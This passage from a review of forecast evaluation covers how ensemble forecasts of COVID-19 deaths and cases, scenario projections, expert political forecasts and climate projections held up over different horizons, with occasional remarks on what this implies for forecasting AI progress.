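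The evidence on trained weights is mixed. Ray and colleagues tested an ensemble that each week picked the ten models with the best relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks and gave model $m$ the weight

$$w_m=\frac{e^{-\theta\,\text{rWIS}_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta\,\text{rWIS}_j}} .$$

They re-estimated $\theta$ every week from recent results. At $\theta=0$, all ten models get equal weight. At $\theta=5$, a model with a relative WIS of 0.63 gets three times the weight of one with 0.85. For deaths, this trained ensemble beat the equally weighted median in nearly every week, because UMass-MechBayes and Karlen-pypm did well consistently and could be identified from their recent results. The hub adopted the trained ensemble for deaths in November 2021, after the 79-week study had ended, so the 0.61 in the table is the score of an untrained ensemble.

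In Europe, however, Becker and colleagues found no consistent gain from choosing the best recent performers, and for deaths this more often made the forecasts slightly worse. They judged models on four weeks of results instead of 12 and chose from a smaller pool, so they may have picked models that had just been lucky. Trained weights helped only where the same models stayed good for months and the hub had enough outcomes to identify them.

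### Waves and the winter surge

The ensemble did worst around the winter surge of 2020–21. Its one-week forecasts had their highest average WIS, 72.7, for the week ending January 16, 2021, when nine of the 26 other models beat it. Its four-week forecasts did worst in the week ending December 5, 2020, with an average WIS of 111.7. That week 15 of 26 models beat the ensemble, but its error was still lower than the average error of all the models, because some of them were very far off.

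The evaluators looked more closely at four waves: Louisiana in the summer of 2020, North Dakota that fall, Michigan in the spring of 2021 and Florida during the Delta wave that summer. In each, the individual models and the ensemble generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. This bias was generally worse at four weeks ahead than at one. The ensemble's 95 percent intervals contained fewer than 80 percent of the outcomes in North Dakota and Florida. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95 percent, but only because they were very wide.

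This is a shared error. If nearly every model is late to predict a rise, the median is late too. But the evaluators warn about selecting waves in hindsight, because a test that counts only the turning points would favor a model that predicts a dramatic change every week, even though it would be wrong most of the time.

### From one week to four weeks ahead

All the models became less accurate as the horizon grew. Across all teams that forecast for the 50 states, four-week forecasts had about 76 percent more error than one-week forecasts. But the no-change baseline's average WIS rose by 96 percent, from 35.8 at one week to 70.1 at four weeks, so more models beat it at four weeks than at one.

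| | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's average WIS | 35.8 | 70.1 |
| Models with a lower average WIS than the baseline | 11 | 19 |
| Range of those models' average WIS | 24.9 to 34.3 | 39.9 to 65.2 |

The lowest score in each column gives a skill of 0.30 at one week and 0.43 at four weeks. These two scores may belong to different models, but for the group as a whole, accuracy also fell and skill rose from one week to four. The ensemble's record fits this pattern, since the baseline had a lower one-week error than the ensemble in three weeks of the study but never a lower four-week error.

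The rise in skill depends partly on the choice of baseline. When deaths are climbing by 20 percent a week, a forecast of no change is 17 percent too low after one week and 52 percent too low after four. Any model that extends the recent trend therefore looks increasingly skillful by comparison, until the trend turns. The published comparison has no trend baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the skill came from extending trends and how much from anticipating changes in them.

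In the European hub, the ensemble's skill didn't rise steadily with the horizon. Sherratt and colleagues report that its median relative WIS for deaths went from 0.69 at one week to 0.76 at four weeks, a slight loss of skill. When they rebuilt the ensemble as a median for the whole year and averaged the score ratios, the figures were 0.61, 0.54, 0.53 and 0.62 at one, two, three and four weeks. For a third hub, covering Germany and Poland, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found that the ensemble's death forecasts were reliable and clearly better than the baselines over two study periods between October 2020 and April 2021. So the evidence for a large advantage through four weeks is strong, but the evidence that the advantage grows with the horizon comes mainly from the US.

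### Reported cases as an early signal

Forecasters had a head start on deaths because people who die of COVID-19 usually test positive weeks earlier. Of the 26 team models in the US study, 24 used reported cases as an input. A simple version of the calculation is

$$\text{expected deaths in week } t+h \;=\; p\sum_{s} f_s\,C_{t+h-s},$$

where $t$ is the latest week with data, $h$ is the horizon, $C$ is the number of reported cases in a given week, $p$ is the share of those cases that end in death, and $f_s$ is the share of those deaths that appear in the data $s$ weeks after the case. Whenever $s$ is at least $h$, the forecaster already has the case count.

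Suppose 10 percent of deaths appear one week after the case, 30 percent after two weeks, 30 percent after three, 20 percent after four and 10 percent after five. If case numbers are steady, all of next week's deaths come from cases already in the data. That share falls to 90 percent for deaths two weeks ahead, 60 percent at three weeks, 30 percent at four and 10 percent at five. From six weeks on, it is zero, and the forecaster has to predict the cases first.

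*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* includes a test of this idea. One of its models predicted deaths from past cases in roughly this way, and another used only past deaths. Two weeks ahead, the first model's error was 22 percent higher than the hub ensemble's, and the second model's was 79 percent higher. The first model was more accurate than a crowd of human forecasters at short horizons, but less accurate at three and four weeks, as its death forecasts came to depend on its own forecasts of cases.

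Sherratt and colleagues give further reasons why deaths are easier to forecast than cases. The deaths that follow a sudden spike in infections are spread over several weeks, so the death curve is smoother. Health authorities count deaths more consistently than cases and revise the counts less. In Europe, vaccination also gradually slowed changes in deaths.

The ensemble's strong results therefore come from horizons at which the available data already indicated much of what would happen to deaths. They are good evidence that combining forecasts works when forecasters have an early signal that leads the outcome by about the length of the horizon. A comparable forecast of AI capabilities ten years ahead would need a signal that leads by about ten years.

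### Up to twenty weeks ahead

Only two teams consistently forecast deaths 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states. Their average WIS was 2.9 to 4 times higher at 20 weeks than at one week, according to the main text of *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. The abstract gives a range of three to five times. Both ranges are for these teams' own models, not the ensemble. They compare each model's score at 20 weeks with its own score at one week, so they measure lost accuracy but not skill.

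Most of the loss in accuracy came within the first eight weeks. The evaluators found no clear overall difference in accuracy between 8 and 20 weeks, as one would expect if the useful information had mostly run out by week 8. The two models widened their intervals at long horizons, but not by enough. The largest increase in their error scores came from outcomes above the forecast, because the models assigned too little probability to another wave.

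*Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021) followed single models for up to 12 weeks across many countries. For models released in October 2020, the median error in total deaths rose from 1.0 percent at one week to 26.9 percent at 12 weeks. This measure isn't comparable with the one in the US study, where the decline appears much less steep, because a cumulative total includes deaths from before the forecast. If a country has had 100,000 deaths and continues to have 1,000 a week, a forecaster who expects 500 a week will be off by about 0.5 percent of the total after one week and 5.4 percent after 12, even though the weekly forecasts are equally wrong throughout.

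Friedman and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted when daily deaths would peak, which is closer to the "when" questions people ask about AI. The median error was 8 days for forecasts made a week before the peak and 29 days for those made eight weeks before. The models tended to put the peak too early.

The reasons for disagreement changed at these longer ranges too. Forecasts for the summer of 2020 had been largely similar, but those made in the fall for the coming winter diverged. Some models were built on the assumption that the virus was seasonal and predicted a rise in deaths, while others predicted a continued slow decline. Deaths then rose sharply in much of the Northern Hemisphere. Averaging the two groups would have combined a theory that was right about the direction with one that was wrong.

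Friedman and colleagues didn't test an ensemble, and two teams are too few to show how one would have done at 20 weeks. If errors at that range mostly differed from team to team, combining more forecasts could have helped as much as it did at four weeks. But if most teams would have missed the next wave, as the two models' underprediction suggests, a larger ensemble would have missed it too. The hub's data aren't enough to tell which is true, even for forecasts five months ahead.

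## COVID-19 cases: why the ensemble failed when the epidemic changed direction

Teams forecasting deaths could use reported cases as an early signal, but routine public health data gave teams forecasting cases no clear sign that infections were about to rise. An accurate case forecast would have been more useful than an accurate death forecast, because cases rise before deaths do. The US hub combined case forecasts in the same way as death forecasts, and the ensemble again beat most single models. But during the growth phases of three major waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside its 95 percent intervals.

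### The ensemble against single models

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluates 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made one to four weeks ahead between July 2020 and December 2021. About 9.4 million were for individual counties. Sixty-seven teams had submitted 15 million forecasts, but the evaluation includes only models that forecast all seven quantiles for enough places in at least half of the weeks.

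Seven of 22 models beat the no-change baseline at the state level, and 11 did nationally. Lopez and colleagues' counts don't support the statement in their abstract that most case forecasts beat the baseline. The seven that beat it at the state level include the hub's own ensemble, so a health department that picked a single team's model at random would probably have done worse than one that repeated last week's number. For deaths, 17 of 26 team models had beaten the same kind of baseline.

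The ensemble was among the best forecasters of cases. It did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory, and its skill was about the same for counties, states and the whole country, while most models did worse in smaller places. Only one model, LNQ-ens1, was better across all the measures. It was also an ensemble, combining three machine-learning models with weights that its team set by hand each week according to the previous week's results. But LNQ-ens1 stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so it wasn't tested on the Delta or Omicron waves. Lopez and colleagues couldn't determine whether its success came from the weights, one of its component models or its data. Several other ensembles did worse.

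Nearly all the models were overconfident. LNQ-ens1 was the only one whose 95 percent intervals contained at least 90 percent of outcomes at every geographic scale, and the worst model's contained 23 percent. No model's 50 percent intervals contained more than 36 percent of outcomes at any scale.

The ensemble's coverage also fell quickly as the horizon lengthened. The hub's leaders, Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), calculated that its 95 percent intervals for state-level cases contained about 90 percent of outcomes one week ahead, but less than 80 percent at three and four weeks. For deaths, coverage was still 88 percent at four weeks. The ensemble's skill also declined with the horizon for cases, whereas it rose for deaths. On average, the ensemble still beat the baseline for cases at all four horizons, but there were long periods in which it did not.

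### From the first warnings to the end of CDC case forecasts

The problem first became obvious in November 2020, at the start of the winter wave. The ensemble's 95 percent intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes for states and territories, even one week ahead. On December 9, the CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020) warned that more case counts than expected had recently fallen outside the intervals. The same page gave a range of 1.0 to 2.3 million new cases for the week ending January 2.

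A month later, the ensemble also missed the downturn. Using data up to January 9, it predicted 1.3 to 2.4 million cases for the week ending February 6, according to the CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2021). The forecast for every state was either stable or uncertain. Cases then fell substantially. Lopez and colleagues report that for national forecasts made around that time, outcomes fell inside the 95 percent intervals only one week ahead.

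Case forecasts looked much better in the quiet spring of 2021, then failed again in the Delta wave that summer. The hub shortened its official case ensemble from four weeks ahead to two on September 6, and to one on September 27. Reich and colleagues explain that they had set no criteria in advance. After looking at the results, they settled on an informal rule that a forecast should not be published if its 95 percent intervals ever covered less than 50 percent of outcomes for more than three weeks in a row. Nearly all the forecasts they suspended had broken this rule.

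The rule requires several bad weeks because a single one is weak evidence of overconfidence. Case counts in different states tend to rise and fall together, so one surprise can push dozens of outcomes outside their intervals at once. Failures that last for weeks and recur in separate waves are much stronger evidence. Reich and colleagues also warn that forecasts three and four weeks ahead can look accurate for many months before a sustained failure. They wanted to see good results through the rise and fall of another wave before extending the horizon again.

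The next wave was Omicron, and the forecasts did worse than ever. For the last set that the CDC posted, in December 2021, the ensemble's average WIS was the highest of the whole period at every geographic scale. In most places the outcome was outside the 95 percent interval at every horizon, including one week. By January 26, 2022, the agency's case page, reposted as HHS's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2022), told readers that it would keep collecting case forecasts but would not summarize them until their performance had improved for a sustained period. (The CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* puts the end of case forecasts in February 2022, slightly later than Lopez and colleagues do.)

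The hub itself continued to publish one-week forecasts. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's *2021 12 28 weekly report* (2021) gives a 95 percent interval of 1.06 to 2.03 million cases for the week ending four days later. The hub's *2023 01 12 weekly report* (2023) shows that the one-week limit was still in force more than a year later. The CDC kept posting death forecasts until March 2023, but its *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2023) cautions against using even the ensemble to decide whether or when a trend will change rapidly.

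### Scoring forecasts by phase of the epidemic

To find out when the forecasts failed, Lopez and colleagues sorted the weeks in each state into four phases. They used published estimates of the reproduction number, $R_t$, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. Cases tend to grow when $R_t$ is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. A week counted as "increasing" if $R_t$ had a 90 percent probability of being above 1, and as "decreasing" if it had the same probability of being below 1. Uncertain weeks between a rise and a fall were a "peak", and those between a fall and a rise were a "nadir". An uncertain stretch with a rise on both sides counted as part of the rise. Because the labels depend partly on what happened next, nobody could have applied them with confidence at the time.

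The evaluators couldn't simply compare average scores between phases, because the WIS tends to be higher when there are more cases. They therefore fitted a regression for each team:

$$\log \text{WIS}_{t,l,h}=\beta_0+\alpha_{p(t,l)}+\gamma_h+f(\log \text{cases}_{t,l})+\varepsilon_{t,l,h}.$$

Here $t$ is the week being forecast, $l$ is the place, $h$ is the horizon and $p(t,l)$ is the phase. The evaluators first put scores and case counts on a standard scale. The curve $f$ adjusts for the number of cases and $\gamma_h$ adjusts for the horizon, so $\alpha$ measures how much worse or better the team did in each phase.

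Most teams did worst when cases were rising, generally forecasting too few, and next worst when cases were falling, generally forecasting too many. The hub ensemble and LNQ-ens1 beat the baseline in all four phases. However, the evaluators compared each team's score in a phase with the baseline's average over all phases, so a bad score in rising weeks partly reflects how hard those weeks were for every model, including the baseline.

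The no-change baseline is bound to be off-center when cases are changing quickly. It still beat most teams in the rising and falling phases, which Lopez and colleagues attribute entirely to its wider intervals.

The evaluators also tested the forecasts on direction alone. They counted a forecast as predicting a rise if its whole 50 percent interval was above the latest case count, which means it gave a rise at least a 75 percent chance. Such forecasts were most common for peak weeks, when the rise was already ending, and second most common for weeks when cases were rising. Forecasts of a fall were common for weeks when cases were falling, but also for weeks when they reached a low point. Most forecasts predicted neither a rise nor a fall with this much confidence.

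### Why the errors did not cancel

Many models forecast cases by estimating the current trend and extending it. Of the 26 models in the US study, only three assumed that social distancing and other behavior would change during the forecast period. Models that extend the trend mostly make different errors from one another while it lasts, but they share a large error when it ends.

Suppose a country has 100,000 cases a week, and cases have been growing by about 30 percent a week. Five models extend the trend, using growth rates of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 percent. Their forecasts for four weeks ahead range from 207,000 to 384,000, with a median of 286,000 and a mean of 291,000. If growth continues at 30 percent, there will be 286,000 cases, and the squared error of the mean forecast will be less than 1 percent of the models' average squared error.

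Now suppose cases grow for one more week and then fall by 20 percent a week. The outcome is about 67,000, all five forecasts are far too high, and averaging them removes only 7 percent of the squared error. The five forecasts are exactly as close together as before, so a reader can't tell from their spread that cases are about to fall.

The ensemble's median is wrong, and its interval is also too narrow. If each model's 95 percent interval runs from 40 percent below its median to 60 percent above it, taking the median at each quantile level gives an ensemble interval from 171,000 to 457,000. This interval allows for errors in the growth rate but not for the possibility that growth will end. Adding more models of the same kind would not widen it.

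One model that correctly predicts the turn doesn't help either, because the median doesn't depend on how low the lowest forecast is. If the lowest of the five forecasts were 67,000 instead of 207,000, the median would still be 286,000. A panel of AI forecasters who all extend the same trend would have this problem too if the pace of progress changed.

A small change in transmission can have a large effect on case numbers within four weeks. Sherratt and colleagues point out that the typical time between one COVID-19 case and the next in a chain of infection is less than a week, so a four-week forecast spans at least four rounds of infection. If each infected person infects 20 percent fewer people than a model assumes, the number of new cases after four rounds is 59 percent lower than forecast.

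A hub could give more weight to the models that best predict turns. The US hub began producing a trained ensemble in February 2021, but Lopez and colleagues found that it did no better than the plain median for cases. Training had helped with deaths because a few models were consistently good, but for cases, a model that did well in one phase often did badly in the next. Reich and colleagues report that Karlen-pypm, which used data on new variants, predicted several upswings fairly accurately. But it often forecast far too many cases near the peak, so weights based on its record during the rise would have been highest just before those errors.

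Better data might provide the missing early signal, but the first attempts had limited success. Reich and colleagues report that digital sources made case forecasts modestly more accurate, mostly when cases were stable. The improvement often disappeared when cases were rising fast.

### Hubs in Europe and Australia

The European hub, funded by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, tested the same approach in 32 countries. Over the 52 weeks from March 8, 2021, it collected forecasts from 48 models and produced 256 ensemble forecasts a week, one for each combination of country, horizon (one to four weeks) and outcome (cases or deaths). Sherratt and colleagues compared the ensemble with 29 of the models. They excluded forecasts made around any data point later revised by more than 5 percent.

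The ensemble beat 83 percent of the single models' scores for cases and 91 percent for deaths. But its median relative WIS for cases rose from 0.62 at one week to 0.90 at four weeks, so it lost most of its advantage over the baseline. It lost only a little skill for deaths. Its prediction intervals for cases had about the right coverage at one week but became increasingly overconfident at longer horizons, while its 95 percent intervals for deaths remained well calibrated at every horizon.

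The hub had used the mean until July 2021 and the median afterward. Sherratt and colleagues' rebuilt ensembles, which used one method for the whole year, had these average score ratios against the baseline for cases:

| Weeks ahead | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 1.12 |

The mean was slightly better for cases one week ahead, but by four weeks it was worse than the baseline. The rebuilt median lost skill more slowly than the hub's real-time ensemble, though the two sets of figures summarize the scores differently, so they aren't strictly comparable.

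Weighting models by past performance did not improve the median forecast for cases. In the five countries Becker and colleagues studied, ensembles of the best recent performers also had about the same error for cases as the median of all models. Poland was an exception, but they found nothing distinctive about the models selected there and suspect the result was due to chance.

Australian forecasters had the same difficulty with turning points. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* (2026) covers 2020 to 2022 and reports that the ensemble generally agreed well with the data, but tended to forecast too few cases at the start of a wave and much too high a peak. In its examples from the spring of 2022, the actual peaks still fell within the four-week intervals, but some of those intervals were extremely wide. In Victoria, one very uncertain model stretched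 the ensemble's interval for March 15 so far that it can't have been much use for planning.

### Pooled human forecasts

Human forecasters might notice a turn sooner than models that extend a trend, because people can read about a lockdown before it affects the case numbers. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* tested this over 21 weeks from October 2020. Volunteers used a web application to set a median and a range for cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, and the researchers averaged the quantiles of these forecasts. They compared this crowd forecast with the median of the other models (five on average) in the German and Polish hub.

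For cases two weeks ahead, the crowd's error was 11 percent lower than the hub ensemble's, and the crowd was also better at the other three horizons. For deaths two weeks ahead, the crowd's error was 26 percent higher than the ensemble's. The researchers suggest that people may be relatively good at anticipating trends that are hard to model, but bad at estimating how many deaths a given number of cases will lead to weeks later.

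However, the crowd did not foresee the main turning point in November 2020, when German cases stopped rising and every method severely overshot. The crowd adapted fastest once the trend had changed, and the hub ensemble adapted slowest. The forecasters may have known about the partial lockdown that Germany announced on November 2 and the stricter testing rules of November 11. Another ensemble study of that fall, *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2021), focused on horizons of one and two weeks because changes in public health measures affect them less. Its ensembles had good coverage but did not clearly outperform the single models. The follow-up, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, covers a period when these measures were fairly stable, which made forecasting easier, but the models still struggled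 to predict the rebound that the Alpha variant caused in March 2021.

The crowd was also more overconfident than the models. Its 90 percent intervals for cases contained 55 percent of outcomes two weeks ahead and 38 percent four weeks ahead, because the forecasters barely widened their ranges for longer horizons. The crowd had lower error than the hub ensemble because its medians were closer to the outcomes.

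Adding the human crowd's forecasts and those of one of the researchers' own models to the hub ensemble lowered its error for cases two weeks ahead by 10 percent. Up to three weeks ahead, adding both was at least as good as adding either one alone, even though the added model on its own was much less accurate than the ensemble. One would expect this if the added forecasts had different errors from the existing ones.

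Only 32 people took part in the crowd forecast. Most dropped out after one submission, and the median number of forecasters for each target was six. The only two who submitted every week were also study authors. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, a follow-up in the summer of 2021, found that a crowd performed about as well as the European hub's ensemble for both cases and deaths, though the result depended on details of the scoring. Participants in that study could also forecast the reproduction number and have software calculate the resulting cases and deaths. This worked about as well as direct forecasts for cases, but worse for deaths.

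## Forecasts of months to decades outside AI

Epidemiologists generally accept that forecasts of an epidemic lose accuracy quickly beyond a month, according to *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*. Researchers forecasting further ahead have mostly made the task easier, either by assuming some of what will happen or by asking about things that change slowly. Their track records cover months for COVID-19, up to 25 years for world politics and up to 40 years for the climate.

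### COVID-19 projections under stated assumptions

A scenario projection answers a narrower question than a forecast. Let $x$ be an assumption about the future, such as the share of people who get vaccinated, and let $y$ be the outcome, such as the number of deaths. A forecast of $y$ has to cover every possible $x$:

$$P(y)=\sum_x P(y\mid x)\,P(x).$$

Someone making a scenario projection gives only $P(y\mid x)$ for a few chosen values of $x$, and doesn't say how likely each value is.

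The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, collected projections of this kind for 3 to 12 months ahead. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assesses the 14 rounds that the hub published between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths under the same four scenarios. Most rounds created these scenarios by combining two levels of one uncertain factor with two levels of another, for example high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less transmissible variant.

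The teams' models often made competing assumptions about how the epidemic worked, so from the fourth round the hub averaged their probabilities rather than their quantiles. At each possible value of the outcome, it dropped the highest and lowest probabilities and averaged the rest. Suppose five models put the chance of fewer than 20,000 hospital admissions at 0, 0, 1, 2 and 30 percent. The plain average is 6.6 percent, and the trimmed average is 1 percent. Trimming narrows the combined distribution, but it also removes most of the influence of a single model that disagrees with the rest.

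A projection can miss because the model is bad or because the scenario's assumptions turned out false. To focus on the models, Howerton and colleagues excluded all weeks after a variant the scenarios had not anticipated came to cause more than half of US infections. For the remaining 292 weeks, they scored the one or two scenarios whose assumptions had come closest to reality. The table shows the coverage of the 95 percent intervals and the ratio of the ensemble's WIS to that of each of two comparators.

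| Outcome | Coverage, ensemble | Coverage, median single model | WIS relative to no-change baseline | WIS relative to four-week forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% | 0.42 | 2.04 |

The ensemble did better than its individual models. Its coverage was nearly twice that of a typical model, though well short of 95 percent. It had the lowest error in 19 of 42 comparisons (three outcomes in each of 14 rounds) and was first or second in 29. Finishing near the top is easier against four to nine models than against the dozens in the short-range hub, but no single model came first as often. The trimmed average also beat the untrimmed average and the median of the quantiles.

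The ensemble beat the no-change baseline overall and consistently beat a trend baseline, a curve that the evaluators fitted to a year of past data and extended. But its results varied greatly from round to round, and in its worst round for cases, its error was 3.33 times that of the no-change baseline. The ensemble was not good at predicting changes in direction. Howerton and colleagues sorted weeks into rising, flat and falling, and the ensemble's median got the direction right 43 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. It predicted only 24 percent of the rises.

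The last column of the table compares the projections with forecasts that the short-range hub made four weeks before each date. These forecasts had the advantage of much newer data. For week 20 of a round, a forecaster had data up to week 16, while the projection used data from before week 1. The projections had 41 to 104 percent more error than the forecasts, which gives some idea of how much a planner gains by updating.

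These results overstate how useful the projections were as forecasts, because the evaluators chose the best-matching scenarios in hindsight. A health official reading a new round of four scenarios could not have known which would come closest. The comparison between the ensemble and its members is less affected, since all the models used the same scenarios.

Variants that the scenarios had not anticipated took over in 7 of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection period (median 16 weeks). The hub canceled another round before publication when Omicron appeared. When the evaluators left out the weeks after a takeover, the ensemble's average error was the same or lower in 64 of 84 comparisons, though part of the difference may be because those weeks were further into the projection period.

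Realistic assumptions did not guarantee accurate projections. In the two rounds before the Delta wave, the scenarios covered the variant's true transmissibility, yet the ensemble had its worst results of the whole period. Howerton and colleagues point to factors the models got wrong or left out, including how quickly vaccine protection faded and how people behaved during the early-summer lull. In the first Omicron rounds, early data from South Africa helped the hub choose realistic scenarios, and the projections followed the wave well for about three months.

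Nobody can observe what would have happened in scenarios that did not come true. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025) illustrates the problem with two sets of projections that are equally wrong about the actual outcome but differ in how wrong they are about the scenarios originally modeled. A good score under the conditions that occurred is therefore only indirect evidence that a model's projections for other conditions, such as lower vaccination, are accurate. The same limit applies to written scenarios of AI progress.

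### Why few long-range forecasts can be scored

Scoring forecasts made decades ahead requires old forecasts, and most of those are hard to score. Working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for records of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it was difficult to learn much from them.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody could check their calibration, and most records had no baseline. Often, nobody seems to have planned to check the answers, which gave forecasters little reason to try hard. A 2022 tournament on long-term risks avoided several of these problems.

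Muehlhauser commissioned a new study to check at least 400 long-range forecasts, but found its results hard to interpret. According to the notes to the review on Open Philanthropy's website, the study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would happen. For example, someone predicted in 1978 that 55.2 percent of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5 percent, so as a prediction of the 1990 level, the forecast was off by 3.3 percentage points. The study counted it as a failure because the share had already reached 55 percent in 1985, five years early.

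The best evidence Muehlhauser found came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose projects used precise questions and proper scores but mostly covered shorter periods. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that experts' forecasts accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in outcomes at one to two years and about 13 percent at longer horizons, usually three to five years. Muehlhauser had expected a larger drop, because people often cite the book as evidence that experts do no better than chance after five years. A later tournament, the Good Judgment Project, identified "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record on earlier questions. They were about as good at picking the more likely answer a year ahead as four months ahead, whereas ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at a year.

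### Expert forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders

Tetlock had also asked some experts for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, the last of which came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Thirteen forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change or part of it would secede.

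The researchers chose topics that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance. Three countries on the nuclear list later tested and declared nuclear weapons: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change, including Russia's borders with Ukraine and Georgia.

Tetlock and colleagues mainly used the Brier score, which is $(f-x)^2$ for a forecast probability $f$, where $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. Their no-change baseline gives every event a probability of zero. Their base-rate baseline gives each event the average frequency for its topic and horizon, which nobody could have known in advance.

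| Topic and horizon | No-change baseline | Base-rate baseline | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

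Accuracy fell with the horizon on both topics, but skill did not fall steadily. Against the base-rate baseline, the nuclear experts had no skill at 5 years, about 0.67 at 10 and 0.5 at 25. For borders, skill was about 0.33 at 5 years, 0.36 at 10 and only 0.12 at 25. These figures are approximate because they come from rounded scores. Against the easier no-change baseline, the border forecasters still had a skill of about 0.35 at 25 years.

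Experts were better than non-experts at forecasting which countries would have nuclear weapons. Looking 25 years ahead, experts gave an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that later declared nuclear weapons and 9 percent to those that did not, while non-experts gave 52 and 13 percent. Experts were no better than non-experts at forecasting border changes.

Tetlock and colleagues take up a possible reason in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to three commentators. One commentator, Daniel Treisman, had suggested that experts can see far ahead where causes work in a regular way. A country needs certain technology and a strong motive to build a nuclear bomb, and specialists know which countries have both. Borders can change in many ways, and knowing about Sudan does not help much in forecasting Ukraine's borders. Tetlock and colleagues test this with the area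 under the curve (AUC), the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not. The nuclear experts' AUC hardly changed, from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25, while the AUC for borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

### Pooling over 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues tested pooling by drawing 500 random groups of each size and scoring each group's average forecast. The averages of large enough groups beat both the typical individual and the base-rate baseline on each topic and at each horizon. The benefit was largest at 25 years. The average of the whole pool also beat most of its members, and the share it beat tended to rise with the horizon.

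This is a direct comparison of an ensemble with its members decades ahead, and it is evidence against the idea that pooling always stops helping at long range. But arithmetic guarantees part of the result, because the Brier score is a squared error. The benefit in Brier points may also have been largest at 25 years because individual forecasters made their biggest errors at that range. Arithmetic does not guarantee that an ensemble will beat most of its members, so that result is better evidence that individual errors were canceling out.

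Tetlock and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method that estimates from the forecasts how much separate information each person has. It did best at 5 and 10 years, but the simple average was slightly better at 25 years. The researchers suggest that forecasters had useful specialist knowledge about the nearer future, while their disagreements about the distant future were mostly noise. However, the elaborate method started from the true base rates, which no real forecaster had.

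All of the study's evidence about successful nuclear forecasts comes from three countries. Because the researchers asked about most countries twice and at three horizons, those three account for ten positive outcomes among 126 combinations of country, year and horizon. Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year, so those two cases were not independent. The forecasters spent about a minute per country and could choose only multiples of 10 percent. As a result, 65 percent of their answers were zero.

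The ranking could have changed if events had gone differently. The experts gave Iran a 52 percent chance of declaring a nuclear weapon within 25 years. Iran did not declare one, but the experts would have kept their advantage even if it had. Their advantage on nuclear war was less secure. In 1997, the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5 percent, and the others put it at 13 percent. The experts scored better because there was no such attack, but they would have scored worse if there had been one. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes.

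### Climate projections and errors in their inputs

Climate scientists have a longer record of forecasting a numerical outcome, the average temperature of the Earth's surface. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with measurements up to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came earlier. The longest covered 40 years. Ten of the 17 projected a rate of warming consistent with the measurements.

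These were conditional projections too. To predict warming, a modeler needs the physics of how temperature responds to forcing, meaning changes in the planet's energy balance from greenhouse gases and other causes. The modeler also needs to know how much forcing there will be, which depends on population, technology and policy. Hausfather and colleagues separated the two by calculating the warming per unit of forcing and scaling it to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

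$$\text{implied response}=F_{2\times}\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}.$$

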